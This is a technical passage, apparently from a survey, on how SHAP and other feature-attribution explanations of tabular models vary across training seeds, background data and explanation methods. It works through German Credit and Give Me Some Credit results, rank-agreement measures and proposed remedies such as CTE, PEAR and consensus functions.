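Let $\phi(x;s_m,s_e)$ be the attribution for input $x$ with model seed $s_m$ and explainer seed $s_e$. The model seed controls training and the selection of settings such as tree depth. The explainer seed controls which rows are used as SHAP's background data. On four tabular datasets, Hwang and colleagues ran five explainer seeds on one trained model for each test input and, separately, five model seeds with one explainer setting.

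| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Training rows | Test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | onset of diabetes | 8 | 313 | 79 |
| German Credit | good or bad credit risk | 16 | 790 | 198 |
| ACS Income | income above $50,000 | 8 | 36,768 | 9,192 |
| Give Me Some Credit | serious delinquency within two years | 10 | 36,000 | 9,000 |

On each dataset they trained five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (an ensemble of trees built one after another), a plain neural network and FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data). The background had 100 rows, the size commonly used in SHAP's tutorials. Most results come from KernelSHAP. Permutation SHAP, which samples the orders in which features are added, gave similar patterns.

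Five runs give ten pairs of explanations for each input. Hwang and colleagues report the percentage of pairs, over all test inputs, whose distance exceeds a threshold. The pairs share runs, so one odd run is enough to make four of the ten pairs disagree. More runs would have taken a lot of computing time, since a single run on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

### Three measures of disagreement

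Suppose two runs give these scores for the same borrower.

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| Run B | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

The Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$, measures how far the scores moved. Here it is only 0.003.

The top-3 Jaccard distance is one minus the fraction of features in either top-three list that appear in both. Run A's top three are income, debt and savings, and run B's are income, age and savings. Two of the four features appear in both lists, so the distance is 0.5. With lists of three, the only possible distances are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which correspond to zero, one, two and three replaced features.

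Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the complete rankings and gives the most weight to the top. If $A_\ell$ is the share of features that the two top-$\ell$ lists have in common, then

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d,\qquad p=1-\frac1d .$$

In the example, $A_1$ to $A_4$ are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which gives an RBO of 0.86 and a distance, $1-\mathrm{RBO}$, of 0.14.

Rank measures also miss some changes in the scores. Hwang and colleagues rank features by absolute score, so a feature that flips from 0.05 to −0.05 keeps its place, and doubling every score changes no ranks. Corsi (2024) found in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that RBO can change substantially depending on how ties are handled. Hwang and colleagues let the sorting program break ties, which could matter for a shallow decision tree, because the features it never uses all tie at zero.

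### Random models as a reference

To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues compare it with the distance between two randomly generated explanations. For Euclidean distance they use a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total $T$ at random among the $d$ features. On average, $r$ leading features receive a share $\rho$ of the total, and a higher concentration $\kappa$ keeps each random division closer to the average one. Two independent divisions $X$ and $Y$ then satisfy

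$$\mathbb E\lVert X-Y\rVert_2^2=2T^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{m_i(1-m_i)}{\kappa+1},$$

where $m_i$ is the average share of feature $i$: $\rho/r$ for a leading feature and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ for any other. This is twice the total variance of one division, because each term of the sum is the variance of one feature's share. Hwang and colleagues set $T$ to 0.4, roughly the average total of the absolute scores across their datasets, and $r$ to a third of the features, rounded down. They vary $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, and take the square root of the lowest result as the threshold. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, that threshold is 0.125.

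For ranks, Hwang and colleagues use the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs of features whose order differs from a central ranking. Two features that are neighbours in the central ranking swap order with probability $q/(1+q)$. They draw pairs of rankings around the same centre with $q$ at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, average the distances for each value of $q$, and use the lowest average as the threshold. For the top-3 distance on German Credit, the threshold is 0.298.

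They chose these values because $q\approx0.4$ matched the variation they had observed, so the reference is partly fitted to the data it is used to evaluate. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) also showed, in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, that rankings drawn with the same $q$ move proportionally closer to the central ranking as the number of features grows. By their formula, $q=0.4$ puts about 14% of pairs out of order with 8 features but 8% with 16. This mainly affects the RBO threshold, since the top-3 distance hardly depends on the length of the list.

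### Training seeds and explainer seeds compared

On Diabetes and German Credit, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background did, with exceptions for some models. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, redrawing the background changed them more. A plausible reason is that models trained on 36,000 rows resemble each other more than models trained on a few hundred, while the background has 100 rows in either case. On Diabetes, those 100 rows are also nearly a third of the training data, so two backgrounds overlap considerably. But the four datasets also differ in subject, features and class balance, so these results cannot establish that size is the cause. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also compared the two kinds of variation and found that KernelSHAP's noise made 11% of feature pairs unstable, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks.

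Hwang and colleagues did not run every explainer seed on every trained model, so they can compare the two sources but cannot give each a share of the variance. Write a score as

$$\phi(s_m,s_e)=\mu+a(s_m)+b(s_e)+c(s_m,s_e),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a$ is the effect of the trained model, $b$ is the effect of the background, and $c$ is their interaction, which arises when the same background shifts two models' scores differently. Changing only the explainer seed gives a variance of $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$, averaged over models, which is the explainer variance. Changing only the model seed gives $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2$, although the model variance, which averages out the explainer, is $\sigma_a^2$ alone. Adding the two results would count the interaction twice. A fully crossed design, with 25 runs here instead of ten, could separate the terms. The interaction enters both results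 equally on average, so comparing them is still reasonable, but Hwang and colleagues fixed only one model and one explainer setting, and other choices might have given a different answer.

Retraining also changes the prediction. The scores must sum to the prediction minus the base value, so part of the distance between two retrained models' explanations reflects output uncertainty. If the model is fixed, the prediction stays the same and only the base value changes with the background.

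Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, reduced this overlap by comparing explanations only between models that predicted the same class. They also separated the random choices that a training seed usually controls together, by training pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in dropout, the random switching-off of neurons during training. Different starting weights generally produced the least agreement about the top features on tabular data, while the effects of the three sources differed less on images.

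The explainer seed does not control all of SHAP's randomness either, because KernelSHAP may also sample the sets of features it evaluates. According to *RelShap* (2026), KernelSHAP uses every set when its budget allows and samples them only when there are too many. Hwang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 sets per explanation. Ten features have exactly 1,024 sets, so on three of the four datasets the explainer-seed results come from the background alone. German Credit has 65,536 sets, so KernelSHAP had to sample them, and the program's seed setting failed to control which ones it sampled.

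When every run used the same background, all 790 training rows of German Credit, the top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs of runs for the two neural networks. For FT-Transformer with 100 background rows, they differed in 26% of pairs, averaged over four ways of choosing the background. Sampling feature sets therefore accounts for a substantial part of the instability on German Credit, and it may also add to the differences between retrained models.

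The problem can be much worse with many features. On a dataset of heart-rhythm recordings with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues kept the limit of 1,024 sets and allowed only ten nonzero scores per explanation. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs of runs. Two runs typically agreed on only about half of the ten features with nonzero scores.

### Stable scores, unstable rankings

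With the model fixed and 100 background rows, the share of pairs above the Euclidean threshold rounded to 0% on every dataset. But for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, 49% of pairs exceeded the top-3 threshold. The top two features differed in 53% of pairs, so the disagreement went beyond swaps between third and fourth place. Hwang and colleagues also identified the feature with the largest average absolute score over the five runs for each borrower. That feature came first in 70.2% of individual runs, compared with about 96% to 97% on the two small datasets.

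Longer lists of top features changed more often. On German Credit, the share of pairs with different top features rose from 14% for lists of two to 46% for lists of five, again averaged over the four kinds of background.

Alice, the rejected applicant from the introduction, is test case 187 in German Credit. FT-Transformer gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk. No two of the five SHAP runs for her case produced the same top three features.

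| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
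| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Existing credit lines, one of the reasons in Alice's first explanation, reached the top three in only one run. But her case is extreme. Under Hwang and colleagues' Mallows model, there is a 0.2% chance that five rankings would disagree at least as much as Alice's, and a 68% chance that they would disagree at least as much as the median applicant's. The median applicant had three features that appeared in the top three in at least four runs.

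The contrast between 0% and 49% is also partly due to the thresholds. The smallest possible change to a top-three list gives a distance of 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the 49% is the share of pairs whose top three differed, however small the change in scores. In the four-feature example above, a change of 0.003 would be enough to alter the top three.

Nor does 49% mean more disagreement than the random reference. Under the Mallows model, with more than a handful of features, two rankings have the same top three with probability

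$$P(\text{same top three})\approx\prod_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1-q^j}{1+q^j}.$$

This is 43% at $q=0.3$ and 16% at $q=0.5$, so the reference rankings would exceed the threshold in 57% to 84% of pairs. The rate for Give Me Some Credit is below that range. A top-three list that changes in half of all comparisons is still a serious problem for someone who has to give a borrower reasons, but the evidence for this is how often the list changes.

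The Euclidean threshold is more lenient and depends on the scale of the reference. It is proportional to $T$, which Hwang and colleagues fixed at 0.4 for every dataset. If the absolute scores of an explanation add up to less than 0.0625, two runs cannot be 0.125 apart even if every score changes sign. Such explanations are plausible on Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers are seriously delinquent. For example, with a base value of 0.067 and a predicted risk of 0.02, the scores sum to −0.047.

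Results with smaller backgrounds suggest the same. With 25 rows, up to 24% of FT-Transformer's pairs on Diabetes and 32% on ACS Income exceeded the Euclidean threshold, but none did on Give Me Some Credit. The 0% therefore shows that scores changed little compared with a total of 0.4, but they may have changed a lot compared with the scores in a particular explanation.

Two rank measures can also disagree about which model is more stable. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air, using 20 seeds that changed both the data split and the training. They ranked 47 features by average absolute SHAP score over many shipments. Over the full ranking, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.92 between seeds, compared with 0.76 to 0.79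 for two tree ensembles. The ensembles gave many features scores close to zero, and the order of those features was mostly noise. For the top five features, the ensembles were the most stable, with overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80, compared with 0.38 for one of the neural networks.

### Clustered and compressed backgrounds

The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background for small problems and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. K-means groups similar rows into clusters and represents each cluster by its average. SHAP then rounds each coordinate of that average to the nearest value that occurs in the data for that feature. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, k-means backgrounds varied little between runs, but the resulting explanations often differed more from those computed with the full training set.

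Both effects come from the averaging. Different seeds tend to produce similar clusters, so the representatives hardly change. But a nonlinear model's output at the average of several rows generally differs from the average of its outputs at those rows. For example, if $f=x_1x_2$, the input is $(1,1)$ and the background rows are $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the full background gives each feature a score of 1/3. If k-means puts all three rows in one cluster, their average is $(2/3,2/3)$, which rounds to $(1,1)$. This row is identical to the input, so both scores are 0 in every run, but they measure a different quantity from the scores based on the full background.

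The size of the departure is less certain for neural networks than for tree models. Hwang and colleagues computed some of the full-background explanations in separate runs. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the predictions implied by the two sets of scores differed by as much as 0.216, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background. For tree models, they differed only by rounding error.

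Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, proposed a different kind of summary, called compress then explain (CTE). It selects real rows whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full data. CTE measures closeness as the largest difference, across a family of smooth functions, between a function's average over the selected rows and its average over the full data. SHAP's $v(S)$ is also an average over background rows, and Baniecki and colleagues proved that a smaller difference gives a smaller upper bound on its error. On Give Me Some Credit, CTE reduced KernelSHAP's average error against the full-data explanation by 39% compared with random rows. Clustering did not consistently match the data better than random sampling, which helps explain why clustering had larger errors.

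More accurate scores did not guarantee a stable ranking. Hwang and colleagues counted how often FT-Transformer's top-ranked feature changed with random backgrounds and with CTE backgrounds.

| Dataset | Inputs whose leader changed in any of five runs: random / CTE (%) | Pairs with different leaders: random / CTE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 8.1 / 10.1 | 4.4 / 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 11.4 / 15.2 | 5.9 / 7.3 |
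| Give Me Some Credit | 67.7 / 62.0 | 42.9 / 32.0 |

On Give Me Some Credit, CTE reduced disagreement between pairs by a quarter, which is a worthwhile gain, but almost a third of pairs still had different leading features. The increases on the small datasets were only four applicants and three patients, too few to show that CTE made disagreement worse.

Hwang and colleagues also tried Lundberg and Lee's original definition of an absent feature, which takes correlations into account. On the Diabetes dataset, 84% of pairs of reruns had the same top three features, compared with 77% for ordinary KernelSHAP with random backgrounds. The two estimators used different kinds and amounts of sampling, so the gain may not come from the definition.

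### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared how explanations varied for confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6), keeping the model fixed and changing the background. In an earlier version of the study, which covered three of the datasets, scores changed more for the uncertain predictions. But the confident predictions also had smaller scores, so smaller changes were enough to reorder the features. On Give Me Some Credit, rankings for confident predictions were at least as unstable as those for uncertain ones with several types of model.

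A model can predict a probability close to 0 or 1 without having found strong evidence about a person. A model that gave every borrower the average delinquency rate of 6.7% would count as confident about all of them, but its SHAP scores would all be zero and their ranking would be arbitrary. Borrowers whose predicted risk is close to the average may also have small scores with no clear order. This could account for part of the result on Give Me Some Credit, although Hwang and colleagues did not test it.

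### Larger backgrounds

Hwang and colleagues repeated the analysis with backgrounds of up to 1,600 rows. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit with random sampling, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% at 100 rows to 19% at 1,600. Using 16 times as many rows should reduce the standard deviation of the sampling noise by a factor of about four, but disagreement fell by a factor of only 2.6. Nearly tied features, like the exactly tied ones in the $x_1x_2$ example, can still swap places. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows removed the disagreement, as expected, because there was nothing left to sample.

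Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, found a similar pattern in a model of deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 backgrounds of each size and ranked the features by their total absolute scores over about 13,000 patients. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of the scores for age from 153 to 11, but the order of the features still shifted, mostly in the middle of the ranking. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports the same instability in the middle ranks across 100 models of credit-card default, while the credit limit ranked first in 96 and second in the other four. Both rankings combine the scores of many people, which can hide instability in an individual's explanation.

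An explainer can keep sampling until the order of the top features is statistically clear, rather than fixing the number of samples in advance. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes one such method, StableSHAP, which takes more samples for some features than for others. In a test on 30 predictions of a neural network trained on census data, each explained 50 times, StableSHAP kept the rate of ranking errors below the chosen limit of 10% or 20%. Ordinary sampling with the same total number of samples often exceeded that limit. StableSHAP's guarantee on ranking errors, like BayesLIME's intervals, does not carry over to a retrained model.

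## Different explanation methods applied to the same model

Larger backgrounds and methods such as StableSHAP reduce the differences between runs of one explainer. A data scientist who applies LIME or a gradient method to the same prediction may still get a different explanation, however long each explainer runs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (first posted 2022, published 2024) named this conflict the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Their study combines interviews, measurements on four datasets and a survey of how people choose between conflicting explanations.

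### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance, all of whom used attribution methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to a prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. The participants were recruited through the companies' explainability groups, so the 84% applies to specialists, and people who use only one method would not see these disagreements.

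All but one of the interviewees thought that the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. They looked at the top features, their order and their signs. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

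Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Let $T_a$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in explanation $a$, and let $r_a(i)$ and $s_a(i)$ be the rank and sign of feature $i$. For two explanations $a$ and $b$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{feature agreement}&=\tfrac1k\,\big|T_a\cap T_b\big|,\\
\text{rank agreement}&=\tfrac1k\,\big|\{i\in T_a\cap T_b: r_a(i)=r_b(i)\}\big|,\\
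\text{sign agreement}&=\tfrac1k\,\big|\{i\in T_a\cap T_b: s_a(i)=s_b(i)\}\big|,\\
\text{signed-rank agreement}&=\tfrac1k\,\big|\{i\in T_a\cap T_b: r_a(i)=r_b(i),\ s_a(i)=s_b(i)\}\big|.
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose one explanation's top three features are debt (−0.30), income (0.20) and age (0.10), and another's are debt (0.25), age (0.15) and income (0.12). Feature agreement is 1, because both lists contain the same features. Sign agreement is 2/3, because debt changes sign. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only debt keeps its place. Signed-rank agreement is 0, because no feature keeps both its place and its sign. Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement (the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order) use the whole ranking or a chosen set of features.

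### Six explainers on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on two tabular datasets, COMPAS (7 features, with a low or high risk score as the label) and German Credit (20 features), and on news sentences and ImageNet photographs. They trained logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each tabular dataset, and a recurrent network on the news sentences. For the photographs, they used an existing image classifier. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input (which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input). The tree models have no gradients, so they used only LIME and KernelSHAP on those. They ran each sampling method until more samples hardly changed its scores, so explainer variance should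 be small.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was similar or stronger on German Credit compared with COMPAS, and the same was true for neural networks compared with logistic regression.

The scores need careful interpretation because each measure has its own chance level. Krishna and colleagues called disagreement non-trivial when less than 75% of features agreed. On COMPAS, they compared the top five of seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 is no better than chance. For rank agreement, the chance level is only 1/7, or 14%.

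The comparison on news sentences used the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this measure is strict. If one word moves from eleventh place to first and the rest keep their order, every rank changes and the score is 0, although the two lists contain the same words. Rank correlation is less strict, but it was also low. LIME's average correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

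The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

### One function, four exact answers

More computation would not remove these differences. Take the function

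$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=6x_1^2x_2+x_2+5x_3$$

at the input $(1,1,1)$, with 0 as the value of an absent feature. The output is 12, and it is 0 when every feature is absent. An occlusion score is the fall in the output when one feature alone goes missing. The table gives the exact scores.

| Method | What the score measures | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope at the input | 12 | 7 | 5 | $x_1$ |
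| Occlusion | fall in output when this feature alone is absent | 6 | 7 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| Shapley value | average rise over all orders of arrival | 3 | 4 | 5 | $x_3$ |
| Integrated Gradients | accumulated slope on a straight line from $(0,0,0)$ | 4 | 3 | 5 | $x_3$ |

All of the disagreement between the methods comes from the term $6x_1^2x_2$. This term is zero if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is absent, so occlusion assigns the full 6 to each, and its scores add up to 18 for an output of 12. The Shapley value splits the 6 equally between them. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, giving 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. The gradient doubles the term's contribution for $x_1$ because the derivative of $x_1^2$ is 2 at $x_1 = 1$.

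The gradient can also understate a feature's contribution if it is read as a share of the output. Sarpong and Commey use the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. The curve has flattened there, so the slope is only 0.034, but setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output by 0.993.

Explanation methods can disagree even on a linear model. The gradient and SmoothGrad give feature $i$ its coefficient $\beta_i$, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients from zero give $\beta_ix_i$, and SHAP gives $\beta_i$ times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. Krishna and colleagues found the same grouping in their data. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed. They point to later work that treats all six methods as linear approximations of the model, fitted over different neighbourhoods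 and with different definitions of error.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the effect of adding a feature on its own (pure), its Shapley value (partial) and the effect of removing it from the full set (full). In the example, the scores for $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ are $(0,1,5)$, $(3,4,5)$ and $(6,7,5)$ respectively. The paper proves that if two such methods fill in absent features the same way, the gap between their scores is a weighted sum of the model's interactions. Here the only interaction is worth 6, and each step from pure to partial to full adds half of it to the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The score of $x_3$ stays at 5 because it interacts with no other feature. If the methods fill in absent features differently, correlation between features is a second cause of disagreement.

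### Uncertainty about importance, or answers to different questions

One can read the spread across methods as uncertainty about which features matter. A loan officer who asks "what mattered most here?" hasn't specified a method, such as a slope or a Shapley value. If every reasonable method puts the same feature first, the officer can rely on that answer without choosing between them, but if the methods disagree, the officer has reason to be less sure. Krishna and colleagues' interviewees reasoned this way when they said that different methods should at least lead them to the same conclusions.

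Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view, that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, their definition of an absent feature, and the path or perturbations they use. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects those choices. The three-feature function supports this view. Its formula is known and every score in the table is exact, so more data or computation could not narrow the spread. Gradient and occlusion differ on $x_1$ because the gradient measures the rate at which the output changes with $x_1$, while occlusion measures the total change in output when $x_1$ is removed.

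Treating the spread as a variance makes the difficulty concrete. Averaging the gradient, occlusion and Shapley scores with equal weights gives $(7,6,5)$, with variances of 14, 2 and 0. The variance of 0 belongs to $x_3$, whose rank depends entirely on the method: it comes last under two of them and first under the third. Now let the Shapley value have weight $w$ and the other two share the rest equally. The averages become

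$$(9-6w,\;\;7-3w,\;\;5).$$

The order is $x_1,x_2,x_3$ for $w$ below 2/3 and reversed for $w$ above 2/3. At 2/3 all three features tie. Neither the model nor the data determines $w$. Including a near-duplicate of the gradient, such as SmoothGrad, amounts to raising the gradient's weight.

The variance between methods also depends on the units of the features, because a gradient is a change in output per unit of the feature, while occlusion and Shapley scores are changes in output. Recording $x_3$ in units half as large doubles its value to 2 and halves its gradient from 5 to 2.5. The occlusion and Shapley scores stay at 5, so the variance is no longer 0, although the model behaves as before.

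The law of total variance still holds with the method as the conditioning variable, provided someone assigns each method a probability. But the resulting "between-method" term describes that person's choice of methods. Variation between methods can still be read as uncertainty in a weaker sense, because the range of scores shows how much the answer depends on a question the user has left open. Computing the range requires a list of methods but no probabilities, and the scores should all be in the same units.

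Part of an observed disagreement can also be plain error. To separate it out, Sarpong and Commey propose checking that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, then measuring each method's approximation error against a larger run. Only the disagreement that remains is substantive. A single method's settings also matter: *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that enlarging the grey square used for occlusion can shift the highlighted area. Sampling noise may matter less, because repeated LIME runs in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* agreed far more closely than different methods did on the news sentences, although the two comparisons used different data.

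### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people from universities and companies, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. As expected, since the researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree". When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends".

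About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. In another third, the person said that one explanation matched their intuition, and in 23%, that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Preferring the explanation that matches intuition is risky if the purpose is to find out where the model has learned something unexpected.

Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements in it. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two used a measure of how well the explanation fits the model. The study's headline figure, that 86% rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

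### Training a model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explainers. Their method, PEAR, adds a reward for agreement to the training objective:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\big(\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction loss, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two explanations of the same input, $s$ is the correlation of their ranks, and $p$ is the correlation of their scores. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. Training needs derivatives, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used the gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two explainers and replaced the ranks with a smooth approximation.

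They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets. On California Housing with $\lambda=0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the two explainers rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement also rose for explainers not used in training, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, which went from 56%, barely above the 50% expected from random rankings, to 79%. Raising agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on the Electricity dataset, and the networks still beat a linear model on all three datasets.

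A network could in principle earn this reward by making every explainer equally uninformative. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data and counted how often one of them reached the top five. With agreement training, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on Electricity and from 43.1% to under 1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, so the explanations did not become uninformative. But the test only detects credit given to useless features, while the explainers in the three-feature example disagree about how to divide credit among useful ones.

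The trained networks also became closer to linear. This suggests one reason agreement rose, since the methods give more similar results when a model has fewer interactions and straighter curves. Linearity does not fully explain the rise, however, because a standard penalty on large weights made networks about as linear with almost no gain in agreement. One possible reason is that some methods report a slope and others a slope times a distance, which rank features differently even on a perfectly linear model.

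PEAR produces a new model whose explanations agree because the model behaves differently. It does not make the explanations of an existing model more accurate. This can be a good tradeoff for a bank that has not yet trained its classifier, but it does not help an applicant whom an existing classifier has already refused.

### Splitting the data into regions

Herbinger and colleagues keep the model fixed and compare explanations within subsets of the inputs. In their example the model contains the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_1$ has mean 0 and $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For an input with both features equal to 1, the pure effect of $X_1$ is 0, because the two values of $X_2$ cancel, while its full effect is 3. If the comparison includes only inputs with $X_2=1$, both effects are 3. GRANITE searches for such splits by growing a small decision tree, choosing at each step the split that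 reduces disagreement the most.

For gradient-boosted trees trained on hourly bike rentals, the disagreement between pure and full effects fell to 30% of its original level after one round of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three. Across three types of model and four comparisons of methods, 2% to 16% of the disagreement remained after three rounds, which produced at most eight regions. The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends, and may need many regions when effects change smoothly.

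The methods converge here because the quantities they target converge, but the explanations now rely on a different comparison, as when Merrick and Taly compared the refused borrower only with accepted applicants. The feature $X_2$ is constant within the region $X_2=1$, so it scores 0, and its influence appears only in the definition of the region.

### Consensus functions

A third response is to accept the conflicting explanations and merge them. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, tested six ways of merging them. They generated four datasets from known rules, such as one that sets the class by whether $F_2F_3/F_9$ is below $F_{17}$, and added irrelevant features. Then they trained five types of model on each dataset, explained the models with six methods and checked whether the five top-ranked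 features after merging included those in the rule.

The arithmetic mean of the scores performed almost perfectly. Averaging the ranks succeeded in only 2 of 20 tests, partly because some methods give most features a score of zero, which makes their order arbitrary. Counting how often a feature reached the top worked better but was unreliable, and the geometric mean rarely worked. The harmonic mean always failed, as expected, because its formula cannot handle zeros or negative scores.

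Banegas-Luna and colleagues' own function for merging explanations did best. It rescales each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them by $(2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1)^2$, where AUC measures the model's accuracy and equals 0.5 for a random classifier. For classifiers, a similar factor gives confident predictions more weight. Banegas-Luna and colleagues credit the accuracy factor with improving the explanation of a poor nearest-neighbour model. That cannot be right when the function merges explanations of one model, because the factor is then the same for every feature and doesn't change their order. The rescaling is a more likely cause, but it can misrank features when scores are signed. Scores of −0.9, 0 and 0.3 become 0, 0.75 and 1, which puts the most influential feature last.

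The larger problem is that the tests score a merged explanation on how well it recovers the rule behind the data, while an attribution is supposed to describe the model. The poor nearest-neighbour model explained only about half of the variation in its target. Such a model typically measures distance over all features, 30 in this case, so a faithful explanation of it would have to give the irrelevant ones some credit. A consensus that names only the four features in the rule may therefore describe the model less accurately, even though it describes the data better.

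### Does agreement make an explanation more accurate?

Explanations of different models can agree because the explanation method misses differences between the models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) explained 27 models of wine quality, from two model families. LIME named the same top feature for almost every model and input, while SHAP's top feature differed between models in 10% to 12% of comparisons. One of the paper's consistency tests applies only where top features differ, so LIME had almost no cases to test and got a perfect score. The paper interprets this score as a lack of divergence, not as validation of LIME.

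One would like to settle the matter by measuring accuracy directly. A common measure, infidelity, changes the input by some amount $I$ and compares the change that the scores predict with the actual change in the output:

$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The answer depends on which changes $I$ the tester chooses, because each method has the lowest error on the changes that match its definition. In the three-feature example, occlusion has zero error if $I$ removes one feature at a time. If $I$ removes all the features together, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are exact, since their scores sum to 12, and occlusion is off by 6. For very small changes, the gradient is the most accurate.

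Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the explanation method that scored highest on one faithfulness measure often scored lowest on another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures on tabular classifiers, observes that having so many measures leaves users unsure how to proceed. Krishna and colleagues recommend deciding first what the explanation is for, then choosing the method that best serves that purpose. A refused borrower needs something close to a gradient to learn whether a slightly higher income would have helped, but Shapley values to learn how much each feature contributed to the gap between their score and the average applicant's.

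## Correlated features and equally accurate models

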